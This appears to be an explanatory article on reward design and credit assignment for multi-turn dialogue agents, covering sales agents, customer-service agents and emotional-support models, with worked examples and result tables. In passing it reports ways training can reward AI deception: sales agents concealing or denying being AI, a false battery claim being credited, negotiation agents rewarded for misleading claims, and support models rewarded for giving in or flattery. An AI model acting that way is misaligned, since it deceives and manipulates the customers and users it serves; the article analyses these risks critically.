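| Call | Reply about the price | Turn score | Session reward | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
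| A | Repeats the whole opening pitch | −0.6 | 10 | +0.86 | −0.30 |
| B | Answers clearly | 0.4 | 0 | −0.93 | −0.44 |
| C | Answers at length | −0.2 | 0 | −1.05 | −1.56 |
| D | Answers in one good sentence | 0.8 | 10 | +1.13 | +2.30 |

The total rewards are 9.4, 0.4, −0.2 and 10.8, with an average of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 5.03. Nearly all of that spread comes from the sales, so the repeated pitch in call A gets almost as much credit as the good answer in call D.

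Normalising the session rewards separately gives +1, −1, −1 and +1. The turn scores average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.54, so the turn score in call A becomes (−0.6 − 0.1) / 0.54, or −1.30. Adding call A's normalised session reward of +1 gives −0.30, so training now discourages the repeated pitch even though the owner bought.

Multiplying the turn scores by about nine before adding them would have produced the same balance. Separate normalisation makes this adjustment automatically as the spreads change during training, but it can't determine how much a sale should count. If repeating the pitch helped make the sale, the company has given up some sales for better conversation. Doubling the weight on the session advantage would raise call A to +0.70. Once nearly all replies are good, normalisation could make a few tokens of extra length count as much as a sale.

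DuCA applies this idea to estimates from two critics. One predicts the remaining turn scores and the other predicts the session reward. The method normalises each set of advantages across a batch of conversations, adds the two sets with equal weight and updates the policy with PPO.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had already proposed normalising each reward separately within a GRPO group in *GDPO*. They also found that a model often concentrates on the easier reward, however the rewards are weighted, so they give the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. For a sales agent, that could mean scoring fluency only in calls that end in a sale, which would leave little to learn from when sales are rare.

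### Results with simulated customers

Yang and colleagues started from a model trained on 31,000 anonymised sales conversations. They used another 10,000 samples to train a simulated customer, which played personas such as a sceptical or price-sensitive buyer. An LLM judge then evaluated the agents on new simulated calls. The compliance score is 100 minus the penalty for violations.

| Agent | Conversion rate | Compliance | Repetition between replies | Identified as a machine |
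|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real calls only | 22.2% | 59.1 | 35.9% | 10.6% |
| REINFORCE++, rewards added | 21.5% | 61.3 | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| GRPO | 22.9% | 65.4 | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| GDPO | 22.5% | 68.5 | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| DuCA | 24.4% | 66.7 | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| DuCA, rewards added first | 24.1% | 64.1 | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no sales training | 22.9% | 65.1 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The headline results are relative changes against different baselines. DuCA raised conversion by 6.82% and cut repetition by 82.28% compared with GRPO, and it was identified as a machine 27.35% less often than GDPO.

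The conversion gain is only 1.6 percentage points. By the sample-size formula in the first section, reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 11,650 conversations with each agent, and Yang and colleagues don't report how many they used. The fall in repetition is far too large to dismiss as chance.

But separate normalisation doesn't explain the fall in repetition. When the researchers instead summed the rewards before normalising them, repetition dropped further, to 1.7%, and conversion was only 0.3 points lower than with full DuCA. Compliance was better and identification less frequent with separate normalisation, but most of the improvement over GRPO must come from something else in the set-up. The critics are one possible cause, since GRPO and REINFORCE++ don't use them, but no experiment isolates their effect.

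Yang and colleagues also give two opposite accounts of why adding the session and turn rewards together fails. They theorize that the large session reward outweighs the turn scores, but they interpret their training curves as showing that the turn scores outweigh sales. Either could happen, depending on the scales of the two rewards. Ten replies with a 2-point penalty each lose 20 points, twice what a sale earns in the café example.

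### Evidence from real customers

All the results in the table come from simulated customers. The only direct comparison with real customers is a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and actual conversion rates across 50 product categories and customer personas. The simulator evidently predicts which products sell easily to which people. But the correlation doesn't test whether it also predicts how the same customers respond to different agents, which is necessary to show that DuCA sells more than GRPO.

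A second check is harder to interpret. Three sales experts read excerpts from calls and mistook 52% of the real customers for simulated ones. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulated customers are realistic, but they don't report how often the experts recognised the simulated customers. If the experts recognised nearly all of them, they could still tell the two groups apart to some extent.

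The judge's verdict on purchase intent is another proxy. In Chen and colleagues' study of 60 human sales conversations, an LLM judge's overall quality score had a correlation of only 0.27 with payment. Its score for pacing had a higher correlation, 0.35, while its score for remembering what the customer had said was almost unrelated to payment. A direct judgment of intent should track payment more closely than these scores, and a company with payment records could check whether it does.

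ByteDance has tested a different sales agent on real customers. In *One Model, Multiple Goals*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) also found that adding rewards, in their case for correct reasoning and good writing, made training unstable. They trained the reasoning first, then used the resulting model as an anchor while training the writing. In a 14-day trial of calls to Douyin users, their agent's conversion rate was 16.53% higher, in relative terms, than a fixed-script system's. Because that baseline is so weak, the trial shows that the agent was useful but not how much the reward design contributed.

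Li and colleagues also compared the agent with human callers and with making no call. The agent's conversion rate was about 89% of the human callers' rate, but it increased conversion over no call by only about 60% as much as they did. These figures imply that people who got no call bought at roughly 73% of the rate of people called by a human. An agent rewarded for every sale would therefore get credit for many purchases that customers would have made anyway. To find out how many, the company needs a group of customers it doesn't call.

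### Rewarding an agent for passing as human

Yang and colleagues measure how often customers identify the agent as a machine, though they don't define the measure, and they treat a lower rate as a sign of more professional conversation. DuCA's stated reward doesn't include this rate, but their turn score penalises some of the habits that reveal that the agent is a machine. ByteDance's reward explicitly includes "human-like naturalness".

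An agent can lower the identification rate by no longer repeating itself, which most customers would welcome, or by claiming to be a person when a customer asks. A developer who looks only at the rate can't tell which the agent did, and if the rate became part of the reward, training would encourage both.

Rewarding sales may also encourage an agent to hide that it is an AI. In an experiment with more than 6,200 customers, *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) found that chatbots sold as well as proficient human callers when customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot. Telling customers at the start cut purchases by about 80%. Those chatbots were far simpler than today's, and the effect varies with the setting. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) found that disclosure lowered truck drivers' response rates to freight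 calls by about 11%. Even this smaller drop would reward an agent trained on real responses for hiding that it is an AI, if the developer let the agent decide whether to disclose it.

According to *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021), a 2018 California bill banned bots from deceiving people about being artificial in commercial dealings. In ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026), an Australian radio host describes talking for several minutes to a property caller named "Daniel" before realising that it was an AI.

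DuCA's compliance penalty covers false promises, but Yang and colleagues don't say whether it covers a false claim to be human. Their ethics statement discusses bias and manipulation but not this question. A safer design would have the agent disclose at the start that it is an AI, and would penalise any later denial. The identification rate would then be useless as a measure, but the company could still measure repetition and clarity directly. Disclosure might lose the company some sales, and a reward based only on conversion would score those conversations as failures.

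### Using the customer's next message

DuCA's turn score depends on the form of a reply, so a fluent reply that confuses the customer can still score well. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) present Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), which instead uses the customer's next message as evidence about what the agent has just done. They tested it on customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family, whose checks of the final state don't depend on a judge's impression.

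Each reaction from the simulated user gets one of three scores:

- **+1** if the user supplies information the agent asked for, confirms a proposal or ends the conversation satisfied.
- **0** if the user is vague.
- **−1** if the user asks for an explanation, challenges a proposal or changes their mind.

The score applies to everything the agent did since the user's previous message, including any use of software tools. FACA normalises it against reactions at the same turn in other conversations about the same task, then adds it to GRPO's usual outcome advantage at half weight:

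$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,A_{\text{reaction}}$$

This corrects the mistake in the laptop example from the first section, where training favoured a false claim about the battery over a sensible suggestion to try another socket. In rollout A, the user objected to the false claim, so the reaction scores −1. Suppose the users in B and D report that the new socket made no difference (+1), and the user in C asks for an explanation (−1). The false claim's advantage falls from +1 to +0.5. The socket suggestion gets −0.5 in B and +1.5 in D, for a total of +1 instead of zero, so training now favours it over the false claim.

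Zhao and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on airline and retail tasks, with three runs for each method. The table groups their nine tests to show where the improvement came from.

| Average success rate | 8B, outcome only | 8B, FACA | 14B, outcome only | 14B, FACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two telecom tests | 30.3% | 47.4% | 38.5% | 83.2% |
| Seven other tests | 35.9% | 38.6% | 43.7% | 44.0% |
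| All nine | 34.7% | 40.6% | 42.5% | 52.7% |

The overall gains are 5.91 and 10.22 percentage points, but almost all of the larger model's gain comes from telecom, which wasn't in the reinforcement learning data. In telecom tasks, the agent guides users through changes to their phones and the users report what happened, so their next message often shows whether an instruction worked. An airline customer usually can't see whether the agent made the right change in a database, so their reaction is less informative.

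The content and timing of the reactions both mattered. In single runs with the smaller model, FACA averaged 39.4% and outcome-only training 34.7%. Randomising the reaction scores lowered FACA's average to 32.7%, and shifting them by one turn lowered it to 33.9%. Reversing their signs lowered it to 15.1%.

Users' reactions can also provide a signal when outcomes don't. During training, the conversations all succeeded or all failed in 39% of the smaller model's groups and 31% of the larger one's, but users' reactions can still differ within such groups. This signal could help train a sales agent whose calls nearly always fail, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test selling.

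But the reactions are an imperfect guide. A customer may challenge an agent that correctly refuses a refund, and an agent can earn +1 by asking for information it doesn't need. In sales, a customer may agree with a false promise. Zhao and colleagues keep the reaction's weight at half or less so that the verified outcome dominates, but this safeguard would be weaker if the outcome were only a judge's estimate of purchase intent.

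FACA also had unusually clean evidence, because the simulator attached a private label to each message, such as "confirm" or "challenge solution", and FACA scored the label instead of the text. Real customers don't label their messages, so a company would need another model to interpret them. "Fine, whatever", for example, might mean that the customer has agreed or is about to hang up.

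## Emotional-support dialogues scored turn by turn

A customer's next message can show whether an instruction worked, but a distressed person's next message often doesn't show whether a reply helped. Some people thank a chatbot but feel no better, and others react badly to a question that later helps them. The training method MICA, first released as MAPO, scores each reply by how far it moves a simulated user towards having their emotional needs met, and also credits the reply for progress later in the conversation.

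The simulated users come from *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), an emotional-support test from NatureSelect, the company behind MICA. One language model plays a person with a fixed personality, a history and a current crisis. Another model, the judge, scores three unmet needs: to have the problem understood (cognitive), to have feelings recognised and accepted (affective), and to feel able to act (proactive). Each score starts at or below zero, and the judge raises or lowers it after each reply. The goal is to bring all three to zero.

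### Why replies can't be compared like for like

GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, but in a support conversation only the first replies answer the same message. Suppose a user writes that their father has stopped speaking to them. The user may describe an argument if the model asks what happened, but may just agree if it says that families are difficult. By the second turn, the user is in a different state in each conversation, and one reply may score higher only because the user in that conversation was easier to help.

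A developer could restore a fair comparison by branching, which means generating four replies to every message and continuing the conversation from each. That would produce 64 conversations after three turns and more than a billion after 15, the limit MICA set for its smaller models. A critic would remove the need to branch, but Zhang, Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid using one in *MICA* (2026). They ran four ordinary conversations with each simulated user and accepted that the replies they compared would come from different states.

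### A score, a return and two advantages

The three needs $x$, $y$ and $z$ locate the user at a distance $\phi$ from the point where every need is met. A reply's score is the reduction in that distance:

$$\phi_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2} \qquad r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t$$

A user at (−2, −4, −4) is at distance 6. If a reply hurts their feelings but makes them slightly more ready to act, they might move to (−2, −6, −3). The distance is then 7, so the reply scores −1.

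Zhang and colleagues also tried using the distance itself as the reward, but the distance depends on everything said earlier, so a poor reply to a nearly contented user could receive a higher reward than a good reply to a desperate one. With scores normalised across the whole group, a Qwen3-8B model trained this way reached 18.2 on EMPA, compared with 38.5 when they rewarded the change in distance.

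The return $R_t$ at turn $t$ is the sum of the scores from that turn onward, with a discount factor of 0.95. Without the discount, this sum would equal the distance before the reply minus the distance at the end. A model therefore can't raise a conversation's total by upsetting the user and then undoing the damage.

MICA normalises the return and the immediate score separately, much as DuCA did with session and turn rewards. Returns varied systematically with the turn number, so MICA compares each one only with returns at the same turn in the other conversations. Immediate scores showed no such trend, so it compares each one with every score in the group:

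$$A^{\text{turn}} = \frac{R_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} \qquad A^{\text{group}} = \frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma} \qquad A = \alpha A^{\text{turn}} + (1-\alpha) A^{\text{group}}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the average and standard deviation of the returns at turn $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are those of all the immediate scores. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the two advantages count equally.

In an invented example, a user at distance 6 has slept badly since a promotion. In one of four conversations, the model asks whether the user ever wanted the job. The question hurts, but the user then admits taking the job to please their family. In the other three conversations, the model only offers comfort, and for simplicity all three score the same.

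| Reply | Distance afterwards | Score | Return | Turn-level advantage | Group-level advantage | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether they wanted the job | 7 | −1 | 4.61 | +1.73 | −1.61 | +0.06 |
| Responds to the admission | 3 | +4 | 5.90 | +1.73 | +2.60 | +2.16 |
| Helps plan a talk with their manager | 1 | +2 | 2.00 | +1.73 | +0.91 | +1.32 |
| *Other three:* offers comfort | 5 | +1 | 1.95 | −0.58 | +0.07 | −0.25 |
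| Offers more comfort | 4 | +1 | 1.00 | −0.58 | +0.07 | −0.25 |
| Offers more comfort | 4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.67 |

On immediate scores alone, the question has the lowest advantage in the group, so training would teach the model to offer comfort instead. Including the later scores narrowly reverses the order. GRPO would also encourage the question, because it would give all three replies in the successful conversation an advantage of +1.73. MICA's scoring also reflects that the second reply did the most immediate good.

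Users can be in different states even when their returns are compared at the same turn. If a conversation helps a user most in its early turns, later replies have little room to help further and can look worse than mediocre replies to a user who still needs a lot of help.

### Results on simulated users and written tests

Zhang and colleagues trained four Qwen models on 727 scenarios, with a larger Qwen model playing both the user and the judge. In EMPA's 30 test cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays both roles, and conversations can last up to 45 turns. The table gives EMPA scores averaged over three training runs.

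| Model | Untrained | GRPO | REINFORCE++ with turn scores | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

GRPO summed the same turn scores into one reward for the whole conversation. REINFORCE++ used each turn's score separately but ignored later turns. Scoring turns separately therefore accounts for about three quarters of MICA's lead over GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B, and for 40–50% with the other models. The rest comes from adding returns and from normalising differently. Qwen3-8B scored higher with the mixture of both advantages (41.5) than with the immediate scores alone (38.5) or the returns alone (36.1).

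The largest model passed an average of 26.3 of the 30 cases, up from 19, while Qwen3-8B passed only 8.3. Scores rose by 15–43 points on EMPA but much less on tests that MICA hadn't trained the models for. They rose by 1.7–4.0 points on EmoBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about emotions, and by 1.3–4.2 on EQ-Bench, which uses role-play and analysis. Much of what the models learned was probably specific to EMPA's conversations and scoring.

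The value of the EMPA results depends on the judge. EMPA tested the judge by keeping a reply the same and changing what the user needed, for example from analysis to plain sympathy. A measure closely related to MICA's turn score fell in 72.5% of 251 such pairs. Replacing 98 replies with platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon lowered it in 82% of cases. So the scoring usually distinguishes suitable support from effusive support, but misses a substantial minority of cases.

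The judge's scores can also give almost no indication of which reply helped most. In one dialogue that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, a user celebrates learning to parallel park, and the judge gives 11 of the model's 12 replies the same marks, though they range from a brief congratulation to a long reflection on the user's ambitions. Training with two other judges changed the models' EMPA scores by less than three points, but all the judges followed EMPA's definitions of the three needs, so this test couldn't reveal a fault in the definitions.

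### Dividing credit after the conversation

A judge who scores replies during a conversation can't know how it will end. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, instead had GPT-4o read finished conversations and decide how much each reply had contributed. Their agents deal with social situations such as negotiations, where each participant has a private goal. If the agent's success at its goal is $G$, on a scale up to 10, and GPT-4o gives reply $t$ a contribution $c_t$ between 0 and 1, the reply's reward is

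$$r_t = G \cdot c_t$$

In a conversation that scored 8, a reply rated 0.5 would get 4. These ratings don't have to add up to 1, so several replies can each get most of the credit. GPT-4o also rated how much each reply helped the relationship and how much it drew out useful information. The final reward was the average of the three scores after each was rescaled. A second model then learned to predict this reward from the conversation so far, so that new replies could be scored immediately during training.

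Yu and colleagues compared ways of dividing credit while training Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows goal scores on the harder scenarios, with a model trained by imitation as the other participant.

| How each reply was rewarded | Goal score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, imitation only | 6.76 |
| The full conversation score for every reply | 5.61 |
| The full score for one chosen reply | 6.64 |
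| Shares that add up to the full score | 6.74 |
| Separate contributions, goal only | 7.21 |
| Separate contributions, three dimensions | 7.81 |

Giving every reply the same credit was worse than not using reinforcement learning. When GPT-4o labelled each reply using only the conversation before it, the trained agent scored only 6.69, so showing GPT-4o the ending made a large difference. With GPT-4o as the other participant, the agent trained on labels that took the ending into account scored 7.17 on the harder scenarios, above GPT-4o's own 6.97, and 8.31 on the full set.

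Human evaluators also found that the agent had improved, but by less than GPT-4o's ratings suggested. Using three dimensions instead of one raised the score by 0.60 points when GPT-4o rated the agent and by 0.09 points (5.80 to 5.89) when people did. GPT-4o had also supplied the training labels, so some of its higher rating may reflect its own preferences. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim may help an agent negotiate a better deal. A judge that correctly attributed the deal to that claim would reward the agent for misleading the other party.

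### Using the simulated user's changes of mood

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a separate judge. The model that plays the user also reports, after each reply, two numbers from 0 to 100: the strength of the user's negative emotion and their willingness to engage with or trust the model. The final values give the outcome reward. For each turn, the score is

$$r_t = \frac{\text{rise in relationship} - \text{rise in negative emotion}}{200}$$

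The training method takes GRPO's outcome advantage and adds 15 times the difference between a turn's score and the conversation's average turn score:

$$A_t = A_{\text{outcome}} + 15\,(r_t - \bar r)$$

These differences always add up to zero within a conversation, so they move credit between turns without changing the average.

Suppose the question about the promotion raises the user's negative emotion by 10, for a score of −0.05, and the next two replies score 0.15 and 0.05. The average is 0.05. If the outcome advantage is +1, the three replies get −0.5, +2.5 and +1. Training would make the question less likely even though the conversation went well, because a turn's score, unlike MICA's returns, doesn't include the improvements that follow it.

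The method still raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4 on EIBench's own scale, where 0 means no change in the user's state and 100 means reaching the scenario's target. Training without turn scores brought the model only to −4.9, and training without subtracting the average brought it to +10.0. The fully trained model scored +16.6 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user instead of Qwen3-Max, which had played the user in training, so most of the improvement carried over. Its score also rose from 16.3 to 28.7 on SAGE, a separate test of emotional support.

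Zhu and colleagues ranked 15 existing models using more than 4,000 human judgments. Their ranking broadly agreed with those from both simulators, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.70. It didn't include the trained models, so it is stronger evidence for the test than for the training. Each simulator also favoured its own model. Qwen3-Max came third when it played the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

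Some EIBench scenarios require the model to hold a boundary while the user pressures it to give in. In these scenarios, all 15 models left the user in a worse state than at the start, while the trained 8B model left the user's state roughly unchanged, at +0.2. The score measures only the user's mood and the relationship, with no separate term for holding the boundary. If the simulated user is happy when the model gives in, training will reward giving in, much as users' approval rewarded flattery in GPT-4o.

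### The quality of a turn and its credit

The dialogue methods above all score each turn, but a score can describe how good a turn is without measuring what it contributed. *TCPO* (Liao, Chen and Tang, 2026) studies this difference in models that revise their answers to mathematics and programming problems. Suppose four successive versions of a program pass 40%, 40%, 100% and 100% of the tests. The fourth version has a perfect score but only preserves what the third achieved. The second seems to add nothing, but it may contain the change that made the third possible.

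TCPO turns such scores into credit through three comparisons:

- **With the best earlier version.** The third version gets credit for an improvement of 0.6. The fourth gets a small bonus for keeping a working program, and would lose credit for breaking it.
- **With later results in other attempts.** If a version brings no improvement before the problem is solved, TCPO looks at the best score that follows. Suppose that similar versions in other attempts led to a best score of 0.5 on average. The second version led to 1.0, so it gets +0.5.
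- **With alternatives from the same point.** For a few of the model's least expected replies, TCPO writes eight alternatives to the same history and compares their immediate scores. If the scores differ, this comparison replaces the previous one.

Liao and colleagues added these comparisons step by step for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. The table shows the share of 500 mathematics problems that the model solved in at least one of eight tries.

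| Credit for each turn | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Result of the whole attempt | 56.6% |
| Score of the current answer | 59.0% |
| Change from the previous answer | 59.8% |
| Comparison with the best earlier answer | 62.2% |
| The same, plus later results | 63.4% |
| The same, plus alternatives from the same point | 65.2% |

Choosing turns at random for the last comparison brought no improvement, so it mattered where the extra computation went.

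MICA's turn score resembles the change from the previous answer, and its returns take account of later results, which the turn may not have caused. If the user with the unwanted promotion would have admitted the truth at the second turn anyway, the question still gets credit for the admission. Only the last comparison in the table holds the situation fixed while changing the reply. TCPO could make this comparison in mathematics because a problem and its earlier answers contain everything relevant, and in a third set of tasks because it could save and restore the simulated apps. The researchers didn't test TCPO on emotional dialogue.

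### Replaying from the same state

Zhang's survey of credit assignment sets out when such a comparison measures a reply's effect. Let $a$ be the reply the model gave and $a'$ an alternative drawn from a stated set of possibilities. The effect is the expected difference between their results:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same state},\, \rho\big]$$

The protocol $\rho$ specifies who continues the conversation, for how long, how the result is scored and which parts are random. Zhang proves that if the experimenter restores exactly the same state before each reply and follows the same protocol afterwards, the average difference is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$.

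The answer applies only to that protocol. In the promotion example, the effect of asking a question instead of offering comfort is −2 after one turn (−1 versus +1) and +3 after three turns (a total of 5 versus 2). Both figures are correct, but a developer who reports either one without the number of turns leaves out part of the result.

With a simulated user, developers can compare different replies from the same state, although the MICA paper describes such comparisons as unavailable. They take a lot of computation, but a developer can make a few without building the whole tree. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user with an explicit record of beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, which the program saves before every reply. In each emotional-support conversation, they returned to four of the saved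 points, tried two strategies with two wordings each, and played every version to the end. At each point, one of the four versions was the original, so each conversation required 12 extra continuations. These helped train a critic to separate the value of a strategy from the value of its wording.

This training raised the support score of a Qwen3-14B model from 0.582 to 0.624 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all of the gain came from more workable plans of action, whose rating rose from 2.36 to 2.68 out of 4. The rating for improvement in the user's emotions hardly changed, from 2.29 to 2.31. Training with one shared estimate instead of separate values for strategy and wording lowered the support score from 0.582 to 0.549.

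If a simulator keeps no explicit record of mood, replaying the text may not restore the simulated user, because the language model playing the user may continue the same transcript in a different mood. Even a perfect restoration shows only how the simulator responds, and Ma and colleagues warn against treating its emotional states as reliable estimates of what real users feel.

### When the text hides the user's mood

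With real people, a developer usually has only a transcript and an outcome. Zhang uses an example with a hidden coin flip to prove that these may not be enough to tell help from harm. The text is always the same. Someone takes action 1 if the coin lands heads and action 0 if it lands tails, and the outcome is always a success, worth 1. The records can't show what the other action would have done in each case. The table gives two possibilities.

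| Coin | Action taken | Recorded result | Result of the other action, world 1 | Result of the other action, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, action 1 would succeed every time and action 0 only on tails, so choosing action 1 raises the success rate from 50% to 100%. In world 2, action 1 would succeed only on heads and action 0 every time, so choosing action 1 lowers the rate from 100% to 50%. The records are identical in both worlds, so collecting more of them wouldn't help tell the worlds apart.

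Suppose that everyone who calls a telephone counsellor begins by saying it has been a hard week. Half sound calm and half sound close to tears, but the transcripts don't show which are which. The counsellor asks the calm callers a difficult question and comforts the tearful ones, and every call ends well. The question may have been able to help everybody, while comfort would have done nothing for the calm callers. Or comfort may have been able to help everybody, while the question would have hurt the tearful ones. A chatbot developer with only the transcripts couldn't tell whether to train the chatbot to ask the question more often.

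A judge that reads the finished transcript, as in SOTOPIA-RL, has the same problem. It might credit the question because a good ending followed, but Zhang points out that knowing the outcome doesn't separate contribution from luck. The judge's explanation could still be a useful guess, and SOTOPIA-RL's results suggest that such guesses can improve training.

A text chatbot can't hear the user's voice, so in its own conversations, its choice between the question and comfort after identical text can't depend on the hidden mood. If enough users reached exactly the same point, comparing their outcomes would reveal the average effect of that choice, but free-text conversations rarely reach the same point twice.

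A developer could get around this by choosing one recognisable moment, such as a user's first mention of trouble sleeping. The chatbot would then choose at random between asking a question and offering comfort, and the developer would ask users a week later how they were. As with the laptop example, detecting a small benefit could take thousands of users' answers. The result would average over users whose moods the text doesn't show, so a reply that helped most people could still hurt the most distressed. The trial would need a way to notice those users and get them help.
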